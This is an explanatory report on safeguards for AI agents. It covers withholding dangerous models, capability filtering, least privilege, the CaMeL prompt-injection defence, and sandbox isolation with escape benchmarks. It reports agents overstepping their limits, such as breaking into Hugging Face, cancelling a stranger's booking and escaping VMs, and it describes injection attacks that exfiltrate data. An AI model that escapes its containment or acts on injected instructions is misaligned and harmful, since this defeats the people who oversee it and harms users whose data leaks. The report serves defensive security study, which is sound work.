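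A developer can also withhold a strong model from the public, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Because this ability could help attackers break into software as well as help defenders repair it, Anthropic offered the model only to selected organisations, on terms that restricted its use to cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page names eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

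Withholding a model is highly reliable against people who have no access, because they have no model to attack or trick. The model is still hazardous wherever it runs. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February, after a 24-hour review to check that it would not damage the company's internal systems. Safety at the partner organisations depended on the terms of use and each organisation's security. Withholding one company's model also does not affect similar models from other developers.

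Withholding a model is a safeguard that lasts only as long as the company chooses. Anthropic states that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks, did not require it to withhold Mythos. The announcement, quoted by the software blogger Willison, said the eventual goal was to let users deploy models of this class safely at scale. Willison thought the risk was credible and that withholding the model was a reasonable trade for giving defenders extra time. On 9 June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the company began a wide release of a version of Mythos called Fable 5, which relied on filters to block cybersecurity tasks. Defenders had only about two months to repair their software before the company switched to filters, a safeguard lower in the hierarchy.

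### Skills with two uses

Anthropic could not simply have removed the dangerous cybersecurity skill from Mythos Preview and released the rest. It describes that skill as "a direct result" of the model's general ability with code, since a model that can understand and change complex software can also find flaws in it. A filter that removed everything useful for finding security flaws would have to remove much of programming. Medicine is easier to separate from biology because much of it consists of facts that appear in identifiable passages.

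ITPro reports that Anthropic experimented with selectively reducing the cybersecurity abilities of Claude Opus 4.7 during training. The model was released shortly after the Mythos announcement. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the commentator thezvi judged it more capable than its predecessor overall but about the same at cybersecurity. A successful reduction would produce this result, but the result does not show that the experiments caused it.

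Claude Opus 5, a later model, shows how hard the separation is to maintain. Anthropic did not train it specifically for cybersecurity, but it still outperformed the previous Opus model in this area, probably because it was more capable overall. Quartz (2026) reports that Opus 5 found vulnerabilities 79.4 per cent of the time, almost level with the 80 per cent of Mythos 5, a restricted model. It turned them into working attacks in only 4 challenges, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. A model that is good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them would be a useful compromise, because finding a flaw is also the first step in repairing it. However, the gap between the two skills may not last as models improve generally.

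Rathi and Radford propose giving the public a filtered model and trusted users a complete one. The developer would need to pretrain only once, because it could then teach the filtered model the missing material at a reasonable cost. The public would still lose the legitimate uses of that material, and someone would have to decide which users to trust.

### Showing that a capability is absent

Nobody can yet confirm that a skill is missing by inspecting a model's parameters, so developers infer its absence from failed attempts to elicit it. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be about 1 per cent, because a model with that rate would fail all 300 about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). This bound applies only to the kinds of attempts the testers made. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that other attacks might well recover more from their models than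 the attacks they tried.

A model can also score well on a test without having the knowledge being tested. On the biology test that O'Brien and colleagues started from, always choosing the longest of four answers scored 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. They removed the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. Even then, one attack on the models' internal processing raised multiple-choice scores but not scores on a harder format that showed no answer choices. The researchers suspect that the attack made the models better at taking tests without recovering any knowledge of biology.

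Retraining a model gives better evidence of whether it has a skill than questioning it does. A model that is hiding a skill, or has been trained to refuse, usually recovers it after a little further training, whereas a model that never had the skill must learn it from scratch. The amount of training needed therefore indicates how much of the skill was there. O'Brien and colleagues cite several earlier works that make this argument. The test can be used even on models whose parameters are secret, though only the developer can run it.

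By this measure, filtering is the most durable of the methods that alter the model, at least for precise technical knowledge. But the evidence comes from small models and harmless stand-ins for dangerous capabilities. Rathi and Radford chose medicine because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities. Neither experiment tested an agent doing long tasks with tools.

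### Looking up what the model lacks

An agent with a search tool can look up information that its developer left out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues gave models 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on biology papers, with and without a passage containing the answer. The filtered models did well when they had the passage. Circuit breaking interfered with the models' use of the passage, so it complements filtering. No combination of methods held up when a model was both retrained and given the passage. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the same reason for doubting that changes to training can guarantee safety on their own.

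O'Brien and colleagues reply that a malicious person could find easily searchable information without the model, so the model adds little. This argument is persuasive for a chatbot that only answers questions, but less so for an agent, which can repeatedly act on what it reads.

Another reply is that a relevant passage does not by itself give a model the skill to carry out an attack. The test questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the right text, whereas a complicated attack requires many steps that no single document sets out. Rathi and Radford expect that an advanced model without the background knowledge would have to reason at length about an unfamiliar subject. Its written reasoning would give a classifier much more to detect.

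O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping sensitive material in a database that a filtered model can consult only when it is working for a trusted user. Because the model lacks this knowledge itself, the provider could grant or withdraw access for each user. This works only if the agent cannot get the same material elsewhere. An agent that can browse the whole web and install software may need no security skill of its own if it can run a program that somebody else has written.

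## Limiting the tools, data and authority an agent is given

A company can also limit the harm an agent does with ordinary skills, by deciding which files the agent can read and whom it can message. These limits work with any model, including one the company rents and cannot retrain.

### Least privilege

Security engineers follow the principle of least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the access its task requires. Doing this for an agent reduces its blast radius, the most damage it could do with the access it has.

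The simplest way to apply the principle is to let the agent read data but not change it. An agent that answers questions about sales needs to look up records in a database but not edit them. Anthropic notes that a company can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more widely than one that can alter live systems.

When an agent must make changes, a company can restrict it to changes that somebody can undo. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, can open a user's folder in a mode that lets it create and edit files but not delete them. It could still overwrite a good file with a bad one, so the user also needs to keep old versions. Similarly, an agent that saves its emails as drafts lets the user correct them before they go out.

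An agent that can read a password can also pass it on. In Anthropic's exercise with the tricked employee, the credentials were in a file that Claude Code could open, and the company concluded that only limits on the agent's environment would have protected them. Cowork leaves the user's passwords in the computer's password store, outside the virtual machine where the agent's code runs. The virtual machine receives a token with narrower rights for a single session, which can be revoked without affecting the user's own login.

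The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026), an industry group, recommends creating a new credential for each task and revoking it automatically when the task ends. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, a fixed database password and a reusable network key increased the damage. CoSAI also recommends a proxy, a program outside the agent's environment that adds the credential to each request. The agent can then use an account without holding its key, although it can still misuse the account while the task lasts.

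### What an agent can reach, and what it may do there

An agent can do harm within the systems it is allowed to use. CoSAI describes an assistant built on Claude that was booking a gym class for its user. The gym's booking system did not check whether a reservation belonged to the customer cancelling it, and the agent cancelled a stranger's reservation without being asked. The agent noted in its log that the system had no such checks.

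A sandbox would not have helped, because the agent used access it legitimately had. According to CoSAI, the agent's permission covered which function it could call but not whose booking it could change. An agent's reach is the set of systems and functions it can access, and its authority is what it may do there, to whose property and within what limits. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) draws the same distinction, warning that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take.

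CoSAI proposes tying every permission to the person the agent acts for, the action, the thing acted on and any conditions. "May cancel bookings" would become "may cancel this member's bookings". Software outside the agent's control would then have to check each request against that rule. In this case, the gym's system should have made that check. The agent's owner could have added one between the agent and the gym's system, but it would have needed data on which bookings were the user's.

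Authority also has to shrink as agents pass work to one another. An agent with a travel budget of £500 might give a second agent £50 to buy a train ticket. CoSAI holds that the second agent should receive its own identity and no more authority than the first, and that the request should fail if the ticket seller's system cannot express the £50 limit. If the request went through without that limit, the second agent would inherit the whole £500.

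### Three powers that should not meet in one agent

Some permissions are fairly safe separately but dangerous together. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against combining three: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. Language models cannot reliably distinguish their user's instructions from those in the text they read. If an agent has all three permissions, an attacker who can put text in front of it can therefore make it collect private data and send that data out.

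Users can easily assemble this combination by accident. An email inbox contains private data and, because anyone can write to it, untrusted content. Almost any tool that makes web requests can then send the data out. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found the problem, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendors fixed nearly all of them promptly, usually by closing the channel through which data could leave. These fixes protect users of those products but not people who connect tools from several sources themselves.

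Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the warning into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes the state of something or communicates externally.

Property C is broader than Willison's outward channel because it includes actions such as deleting a file. An agent that needs all three properties should run only under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions.

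Meta applies the rule to an imaginary email assistant. The assistant could give up A by reading only messages from trusted senders, B by working in a test environment with no real data, or C by sending messages only to trusted recipients or after the user has approved the draft. An agent can sometimes change configuration partway through a job, for instance by browsing the web first and then losing the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems.

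The rule is easy to apply, but it makes the assistant much less useful. An assistant that ignores strangers will miss new customers, and one without real data cannot manage an inbox. Having the user approve drafts preserves more of its usefulness, but Meta concedes that a user may confirm a warning blindly. Meta also presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege, because it does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, which can cause damage without any attacker, as happened with the gym agent.

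### Designs that hold whatever the model decides

A more precise approach lets the agent keep all three powers but controls how they interact. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to provide reliable guarantees, so their six designs restrict what an agent can do.

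| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the data, which the model does not read |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads untrusted data | Change the content of a planned action, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get the attacker's own document misjudged |
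| Dual LLM | One model plans and never sees untrusted data; another reads the data and has no tools | Tamper with text that the second model drafts |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a program, which ordinary software runs | Change the content of an action in the program |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence which action the model chooses at the start |

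Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the boss. Under "plan, then execute", the model first makes a fixed plan to read the calendar and then send one email to the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry could put false information in the email. But even if the entry completely misled the model, it could not add a second email or change the recipient, because the software carries out only the steps in the plan.

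### One email task in CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and co-authors at Google DeepMind presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), is a well-known system of this kind. It adds a program and a set of security policies to the dual LLM design that Willison proposed in 2023. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) works through a task in which a user asks to send Bob a reminder about tomorrow's meeting, and Bob's address is in the latest email. CaMeL handles this task in four steps.

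1. The planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the latest email, has Bob's address extracted from it, and sends a reminder to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and tags it as untrusted.
3. The interpreter passes the email to a quarantined model, which has no tools and must return an email address. The interpreter tags the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
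4. Before it sends anything, the interpreter checks the policy for sending email, which requires a trusted recipient. If Bob's address is one that the user's policies already trust, the reminder goes out. If not, the interpreter can ask the user to approve it.

Now suppose the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's password-reset messages to a stranger. The instruction may completely fool the quarantined model, but that model cannot forward anything, and the program has no step that does. At most, the attacker can make the model return the wrong address. Willison's original design had no defence against this, which would have mattered greatly if the user had been sending Bob a confidential document. In CaMeL, the policy check in the last step catches a stranger's address but not that of another trusted contact, so the reminder could still go to the wrong colleague.

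The interpreter enforces a policy when the agent tries to use a tool because, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, some of the facts needed for a decision may be known only then. The check depends on the tags, not on what the text means, so clever wording cannot influence it.

CaMeL's guarantee has two parts, neither of which requires a model to recognise an attack. The first is that untrusted data cannot add steps to the plan, whatever the quarantined model does. This assumes that the planning model wrote a sensible plan from an honest request. The second is a set of policies that apply to any plan, including a mistaken or malicious one, but block only the actions that someone thought to forbid.

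### What the tests found

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack environments. Testers measure security by adding prompt injections to the data the agent reads.

CaMeL has done very well on security. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), the original evaluation counted two attacks as successful. In one, a user told the agent to make a payment according to a document, which CaMeL's designers place outside the threats it addresses. The other was a scoring error, in which the agent's quotation of hotel reviews was scored as a successful attack. In later reruns, *SecureClaw* (2026) recorded no successes in 629 attacks, and *AgentSys* (2026), which used the small model GPT-4o-mini, found that CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from about 31 per cent to zero.

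The true success rate could still be almost 0.5 per cent if the only evidence were a sample of 629 failed attacks. The design is stronger evidence because it explains why attacks of this type fail. The test mainly checks that the software implements the design correctly.

The policies are essential to the protection. *The LLMbda Calculus* tested CaMeL with its policy checks switched off, and 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model. With the checks on, every attack failed, but the agent's usefulness fell sharply. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) found the same dependence when it tested FIDES, a related Microsoft system, on AgentDojo. An ordinary agent suffered 152 genuine successful attacks, FIDES without policy checks suffered 21, and FIDES with them suffered none.

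*INFUSE* (2026) reports a less favourable result for agents that work in a shell, where a check modelled on CaMeL left the attack success rate roughly unchanged. The check used a policy fixed in advance but did not reproduce the full CaMeL system, and the researchers limit their conclusion to their own adaptation. The result suggests that a policy check gives little protection without the rest of the architecture. A shell may also be an especially hard case because its commands are so general. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a plan containing only harmless-looking file commands could still put sensitive files on a public drive.

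### The cost in usefulness

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes the loss of usefulness in CaMeL's original evaluation as comparatively modest, but later tests found larger losses. In the *AgentSys* test, CaMeL reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 64 to 30 per cent. In the *SecureClaw* test, CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL significantly slower than simpler defences based on prompts or filters.

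Part of this loss comes from the model's limited skill. CaMeL's planning model has to write a program to handle data it has not seen, which is harder than reading each result and deciding what to do next. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks that several agents carry out together. CaMeL reduced the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. A company today would therefore probably see a smaller loss than the 30 per cent in the *AgentSys* test, which used a much weaker model.

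The rest of the loss comes from the tasks, so no improvement in the model will remove it. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the policies exist to prevent. Costa and colleagues sorted the tasks by whether the correct sequence of actions depends on data the agent has yet to read. The sequence did in 5 per cent of office tasks, about 44 per cent of banking tasks and 43 per cent of Slack tasks, or about a fifth of all 97 tasks. The low office figure is consistent with the view of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues that an email and calendar assistant would lose little by fixing its plan in advance.

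Designers can recover some of these tasks by letting a small amount of information through. Suppose a user asks an agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The planning model needs to know whether there is a request, but it does not need to see the emails. In FIDES, a quarantined model can read them and answer only yes or no. A malicious email might still cause the agent to create a bogus meeting, but a yes or no is unlikely to carry an instruction.

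Even with such techniques, FIDES running on GPT-4o completed about 50 per cent of tasks on average across the four environments. An ordinary agent completed 84 per cent without policy checks and 42 per cent with the same kind of checks as FIDES. When both used o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from about 8 to 16 percentage points.

Fixing an agent's plan in advance is harder for long, open-ended jobs. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026), a position paper, argues that complex tasks require an agent to revise both its plan and its policies as it works. For example, a coding agent cannot plan a repair until it has read the error message. But if the agent revises its plan based on untrusted data, it loses the protection of a plan fixed beforehand, unless something trustworthy approves the revision.

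Whether CaMeL's protection is worth the useful work lost also depends on how well the model resists attacks without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo for teams of agents and made 949 attacks on each model. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1 per cent of the time against GPT-4.1 but never against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution against concluding that a company using GPT-5.5 would gain nothing from CaMeL, because the benchmark's attacks did not adapt to the model, and adaptive attackers in large tests have broken every leading model tried. CaMeL's protection does not weaken as attackers improve their wording, so it is most valuable where a single successful attack would do serious harm.

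### What the guarantee leaves out

CaMeL requires someone to write and update security policies, which its designers acknowledge is a burden. Willison admires the system but worries about requiring ordinary users to think about security policies, which he finds difficult himself after two decades of security work.

The tags also have to be correct. Costa and colleagues labelled a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. This gave the experiment a clear baseline, but a company doesn't know in advance where attacks will come from. If it tags a supplier's messages as trustworthy and an attacker takes over the supplier's account, the policies will let the attacker's instructions through. The perfect scores on AgentDojo therefore show what the system can do when it is configured correctly.

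An agent can also still do harm within its authority. Anthropic describes a case in which a malicious file led Cowork to upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. Cowork cannot function without contacting Anthropic's service, so the destination was on the approved list. Nothing limited whose account the agent could use there, and the gym's booking system had the same gap. Anthropic now accepts such requests only if they carry the session's own token.

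A guarantee for one agent may not extend to several. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and an attack still made the team send job applicants' details to an outside address. Each agent's protection depends on the request it receives being trustworthy, and a request from another agent may not be. They proved that, under mild assumptions about what the agents can do, the guarantee fails for any such team with a tool that returns untrusted data. In their benchmark, attacks succeeded only 0.2 per cent of the time on average when each agent had CaMeL, compared with 12.9 per cent without it. A version that keeps instructions and data separate between agents reduced the rate to zero, but lowered usefulness on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 points on average.

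Permissions also tend to accumulate. Anthropic says that a year earlier it would have rejected out of hand giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine. Each addition may be reasonable, but together they can create combinations that nobody has reviewed. For example, an agent that reads private files gains all three of Willison's powers when someone connects it to the web. Credentials that expire after each task counteract this, because someone has to justify the access again rather than remember to remove it.

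### Inherent safeguard or added control

Withholding access from an agent is an inherent safeguard, although it lasts only until someone grants the access. A rule that software checks at each request, such as CaMeL's policy checks, is an added control. The separation between CaMeL's two models is closer to an inherent safeguard, because the planning model never reads the attacker's text and the model that reads it has no tools.

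An attacker can eventually beat a classifier by trying repeatedly, but repetition doesn't help against a correct policy check. If the policy has a gap, however, every attack that fits the gap gets through, at every company that uses the same policy. A company therefore learns more about a policy by examining what it permits than by running repeated random attacks against it.

For an agent with a narrow job, such as answering questions from a database, withholding access is the most dependable choice and does little to limit its usefulness. An email assistant needs more access, but its plans seldom depend on what strangers write, so separating planning from untrusted data works well. A coding agent has to read unfamiliar material and change its plans in response, and it needs much of the access it has. Permission limits can reduce the damage it could do, but it relies more on other safeguards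 than the other two agents do.

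## Sandboxing

A coding agent with tight permissions can still do a lot of damage, because it writes and runs programs. A sandbox puts the same limits on all those programs, harmful or not.

### What a sandbox bounds

Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a shop's website. The sandbox stops the programs the agent runs from seeing or interfering with the developer's other programs. It can also cap how much memory and time the agent's programs use. It gives them access to one folder, the workspace that holds the website's code, and hides the rest of the disk. It lets them connect to a few outside services, such as a site that supplies software packages, or to none. It keeps the developer's passwords and keys outside the sandbox, where the agent's programs cannot read them.

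These limits have to apply to every program the agent starts. A check on the agent's commands alone would show that it ran a program called "test" but not which files that program opened. Sandboxes therefore usually rely on the operating system to enforce them, since it handles every request to open a file or make a connection.

### Grades of isolation

The kernel is the part of the operating system that handles requests from programs. A flaw in it can let a program exceed its limits, so levels of isolation differ mainly in how much of the host computer's kernel the agent's code can reach.

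| Grade | What separates the agent's code from the host | What an escape usually requires |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Rules that the host's kernel applies to one program and whatever it starts | A gap in the rules or a flaw in the host's kernel |
| Container | A separate view of files, processes and network, on the host's kernel | A configuration mistake or a flaw in the host's kernel |
| Hardened container | A second kernel, running as an ordinary program, that handles the code's requests | A flaw in the second kernel, then one in the part of the host still within reach |
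| Virtual machine | A simulated computer with its own kernel | A flaw in the software that simulates the computer, or in the host's support for it |

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on shared servers, warns that a single flaw in the shared kernel is enough to escape from a standard container. It recommends either gVisor, a hardened container, or Kata Containers, which places containers inside lightweight virtual machines. gVisor slows programs that make many requests to the kernel. The design also calls for a new sandbox for every session, because a reused sandbox can carry material from one user to the next.

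Each device that a virtual machine simulates, such as a screen or a network card, is software on the host that the agent can attack. Micro-VMs, such as Amazon's Firecracker, leave out most of these devices. *Tracekit Box* (2026) uses Firecracker because its designers consider it the most strongly isolated option that still starts fast enough to give every job its own machine.

The order of the lower grades is less certain. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a micro-VM sandbox for Apple computers, treats containers as weaker than micro-VMs but leaves open how Apple's process sandbox compares, because that depends on the kind of attack.

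### Egress control

Network access is the hardest limit to set because most agents need some of it. Egress control usually routes all of the agent's traffic through a proxy that blocks any destination not on an approved list.

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* requires control of outbound network traffic. It also requires blocking the agent from writing outside its workspace and from changing configuration files anywhere, because programs outside the sandbox often act on those files. It recommends a separate kernel but does not require one. These priorities make sense for prompt injection, since an agent that follows a hidden instruction can send data out over an ordinary connection without escaping the sandbox. The Coalition for Secure AI found that in most of the incidents it reviewed, the agent had used network access that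 somebody had given it, deliberately or by mistake.

A strongly isolated sandbox can still leak data if its egress control is faulty. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the security startup AIR found a flaw in the network filter of Vercel Sandbox, a commercial product built on Firecracker, that could let an agent send data to unapproved destinations. Docker Sandboxes also runs agents in micro-VMs and keeps their credentials outside. According to PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk*, a flaw that Docker fixed in November 2026 could still have disclosed those credentials to unauthorised destinations. Neither flaw required an agent to break out of its virtual machine.

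### A scale from 0 to 4

Vendors call all of these arrangements "sandboxes", which makes products hard to compare. The *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, a public project that began in March 2026, scores the strength of each limit from 0 to 4. The table applies the scale to network access.

| Score | Type of enforcement | Example for network access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The agent can contact any site |
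| 1 | Cooperative: the process can ignore the rule | A setting asks programs to use a proxy |
| 2 | Software: the process cannot bypass the rule from inside, but an operator can change it | All traffic has to pass through the proxy |
| 3 | Kernel: nothing can lift the rule once it applies | The kernel refuses the process's connections |
| 4 | Structural: the resource does not exist inside the sandbox | The environment has no network device |

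The taxonomy scores seven layers separately: the four limits described above, plus caps on resources, control over destructive actions, and logging. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion article by the chief executive of the software company Coder, explains that a sandbox counts as protected against data theft only if its file, network and credential layers all score at least 2. Since no product does well on all seven layers, the taxonomy advises users to combine products and take the highest score at each layer.

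The scale closely resembles the hierarchy of controls. A score of 4 corresponds to Kletz's absent chemical, and a score of 1 is little better than a written instruction. The scale also shares the hierarchy's main weakness of ranking types of enforcement without measuring how often they fail. For example, a micro-VM scores 4 for isolation and a missing network device scores 4 for the network, even though the micro-VM is software that may have many flaws and the missing device can't have any. The project inferred nearly all of the scores from the products' documentation, so they are mostly untested.

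### Eighteen ways out of a container

In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), measured how well agents escape from containers. They put each agent in a container with a deliberate weakness and told it to read a file outside. The container ran inside a virtual machine, so an agent that got out was still confined. The agents knew they were in a container and had to escape, but not what the weakness was.

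The benchmark SandboxEscapeBench has 18 scenarios based on publicly known weaknesses. Four involve the software that manages groups of containers, eight involve container settings and the software that runs containers, and six involve the kernel. An expert rated each scenario from 1 to 5 by how long an experienced professional would need, and two others checked the ratings. Each model attempted every scenario five times.

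In the first results, published in March 2026, leading models usually solved the two easiest levels, which would take a professional less than half an hour. Many of these scenarios involved configuration mistakes that developers commonly make. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded on 40 per cent of attempts at level 3. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reports that no model solved any scenario at levels 4 and 5, the hardest of which would take an experienced professional one to two hours. Success rates rose steadily as the researchers let the models work longer, and many attempts cost only about a dollar.

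A model could score low for reasons other than the strength of the container. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 27 per cent of attempts, compared with 50 per cent for the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that a change in training may have weakened it. But GPT-5.2 also stopped before using up its budget in 92 per cent of its failures, and it often questioned whether it had permission. Its score may therefore understate what it could do if it kept trying.

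The results were out of date within two months. Claude Mythos Preview, with a budget 40 times larger, solved every scenario at least once in five attempts. It failed on 14 of about 90 attempts, and the sandbox had stopped responding in all 14. The researchers count a crash as a failed escape because in a real deployment it would end the attempt and attract attention.

Every container in the benchmark has a weakness, so these figures measure only an agent's skill at exploiting one, not a container's probability of failure on demand. If 5 per cent of a company's containers had such a weakness, an agent that always found and exploited it would escape from 5 per cent of them. As agents approach that level of skill, a container's reliability depends almost entirely on how rarely its operators leave a weakness in it. Even careful operators leave some, and while the researchers were building the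 benchmark, the models found four ways out that they had not intended.

Marchand and colleagues advise developers to treat ordinary Docker containers as insufficient by default. They cite similar guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends a virtual machine as the minimum, with a container inside it.

### An ordinary virtual machine does not hold

SandboxEscapeBench does not cover unknown flaws or escapes from virtual machines. An engineer at the security company Trail of Bits tested both in August 2026, using GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes how the engineer told the model to break out of the kind of virtual machine they would normally use as a sandbox.

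The engineer counts three escapes, although the first was incomplete. About an hour into that attempt, the agent crashed the host computer while trying to exploit a flaw disclosed a few weeks earlier. No exploit for the flaw was public, so the agent had written its own. Cybernews' *Massive zero-day* reports that Google had paid the flaw's discoverer $250,000.

After the engineer installed the latest updates, the agent escaped through known flaws that this version of Linux had not fixed. The engineer then rebuilt the virtual machine from the newest source code with as few features as possible. The agent worked for roughly 12 hours and escaped again, using several previously unreported flaws.

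The same model did not escape from Firecracker, though it crashed the host. The engineer thinks it might have escaped with more time, but calls Firecracker a substantially harder target.

*Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) relayed the result with the comment "It won't work". Some readers of Schneier's blog objected that virtual machines were originally meant to let several trusted systems share a computer, not to serve as sandboxes. Another doubted that the agent would have had much success if it had been unable to do research and download tools, and the test did not settle that point. The test was also a single trial on one engineer's computer, with an agent that started outside the virtual machine and could enter it freely. It therefore gives no failure rate, but one complete escape refutes the assumption that a virtual machine will always contain an agent.

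Firecracker's good result also needs a qualification, because in October 2026 the researcher Paulos Yibelo disclosed a Linux kernel flaw that he had turned into a full escape from a Firecracker micro-VM. According to iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout*, his team used GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. The flaw was in the host's kernel, outside Firecracker, and Yibelo ran Firecracker without the extra layer of confinement that production systems are supposed to have. Amazon said its cloud services were unaffected. Companies that run micro-VMs on their own computers had to update the host and restart it.

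### What held and what failed at Anthropic

Tests of how well agents can escape a sandbox leave out most of what goes wrong in ordinary use. Anthropic has described two years of experience with three products, each isolated to a different degree.

- The chat service claude.ai runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers and deletes the files after each session.
- Claude Code works on a developer's own computer in a process sandbox, which lets it write only in the workspace and blocks network access unless the user allows it. This cut the number of times it had to ask for permission by 84 per cent.
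- Claude Cowork runs code in a full virtual machine, because office workers cannot be expected to judge whether a shell command is safe.

The standard components held in all three. The part that failed was a proxy that Anthropic had written itself, and the company concludes that "the weakest layer is the one you built yourself". It argues that attackers have spent years testing widely used isolation software but have not tested a new component in this way. Anthropic published this account in May 2026, before the Trail of Bits test, so the standard components may have held partly because the attackers they had faced until then had limited skill.

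This proxy checked only the destination, so it let Cowork upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic now treats approving an address as granting every function that an agent can reach there. An operator who approves a file-sharing site for downloads may also be allowing uploads to any account on that site.

In the phishing exercise that worked in 24 of 25 runs, the instructions came from the user, so Anthropic's model-level defences, which check for actions that depart from what the user wants, had no departure to detect. The company thinks a human contractor would have complied too. Limits on the environment could have stopped the theft, either by hiding the folder that held the credentials or by blocking the connection to the attacker's address.

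Other failures occurred because the boundary applied too late. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three cases in which material from a downloaded project could take effect in Claude Code before the user agreed to trust the project. Anthropic fixed this by having Claude Code read such material only after the user agrees.

Stronger isolation also weakened another safeguard. Companies use endpoint security software to monitor employees' computers for signs of attack, but this software could not detect activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve a record of events afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

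Sandboxing also made Cowork less reliable. At first, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and nothing outside could lift the restrictions. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork was unusable. Anthropic moved the part that directs the agent outside and left only code execution inside. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal, since the virtual machine still controls the code's access to files and the network.

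### Badly built, or bound to fail

Security specialists disagree about how to interpret such failures, and the disagreement intensified after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026) tried to judge between the competing interpretations.

One side blames poorly built sandboxes. The Coder executive calls the escape a red herring, because so many sandboxes lack basic access controls, and believes a properly configured one would have changed the outcome. Specialists quoted in Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) said such breakouts were nothing new and the AI companies had lacked the controls to notice them in time. Good evidence supports this view. In one series of tests that the security firm Irregular ran for OpenAI, models reached the internet because somebody had misconfigured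 an environment that was meant to be offline. The easiest scenarios in SandboxEscapeBench also involved misconfigured environments. CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* claims none of the security company's attacking agents has ever escaped its seven layers of control, though this is a vendor's account of its own tests.

The other side holds that agents able to find unknown flaws will eventually escape any sandbox. The third Trail of Bits escape supports this, because the engineer had by then done everything a careful operator would do and more. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the company set its strongest models to attack copies of its own training environment, and that the findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. James Mickens, a computer scientist at Harvard, has argued for new kinds of software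 and hardware that would make escapes harder. In Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), he recalls that as recently as 2025 some people dismissed the danger as science fiction.

The first view explains most of the known incidents, but it is hard to disprove if every sandbox that fails counts as badly built. A sandbox that was considered sound would then be relabeled as badly built once somebody discovered a flaw in it. "Properly configured" is a useful guide only if an operator can check it beforehand.

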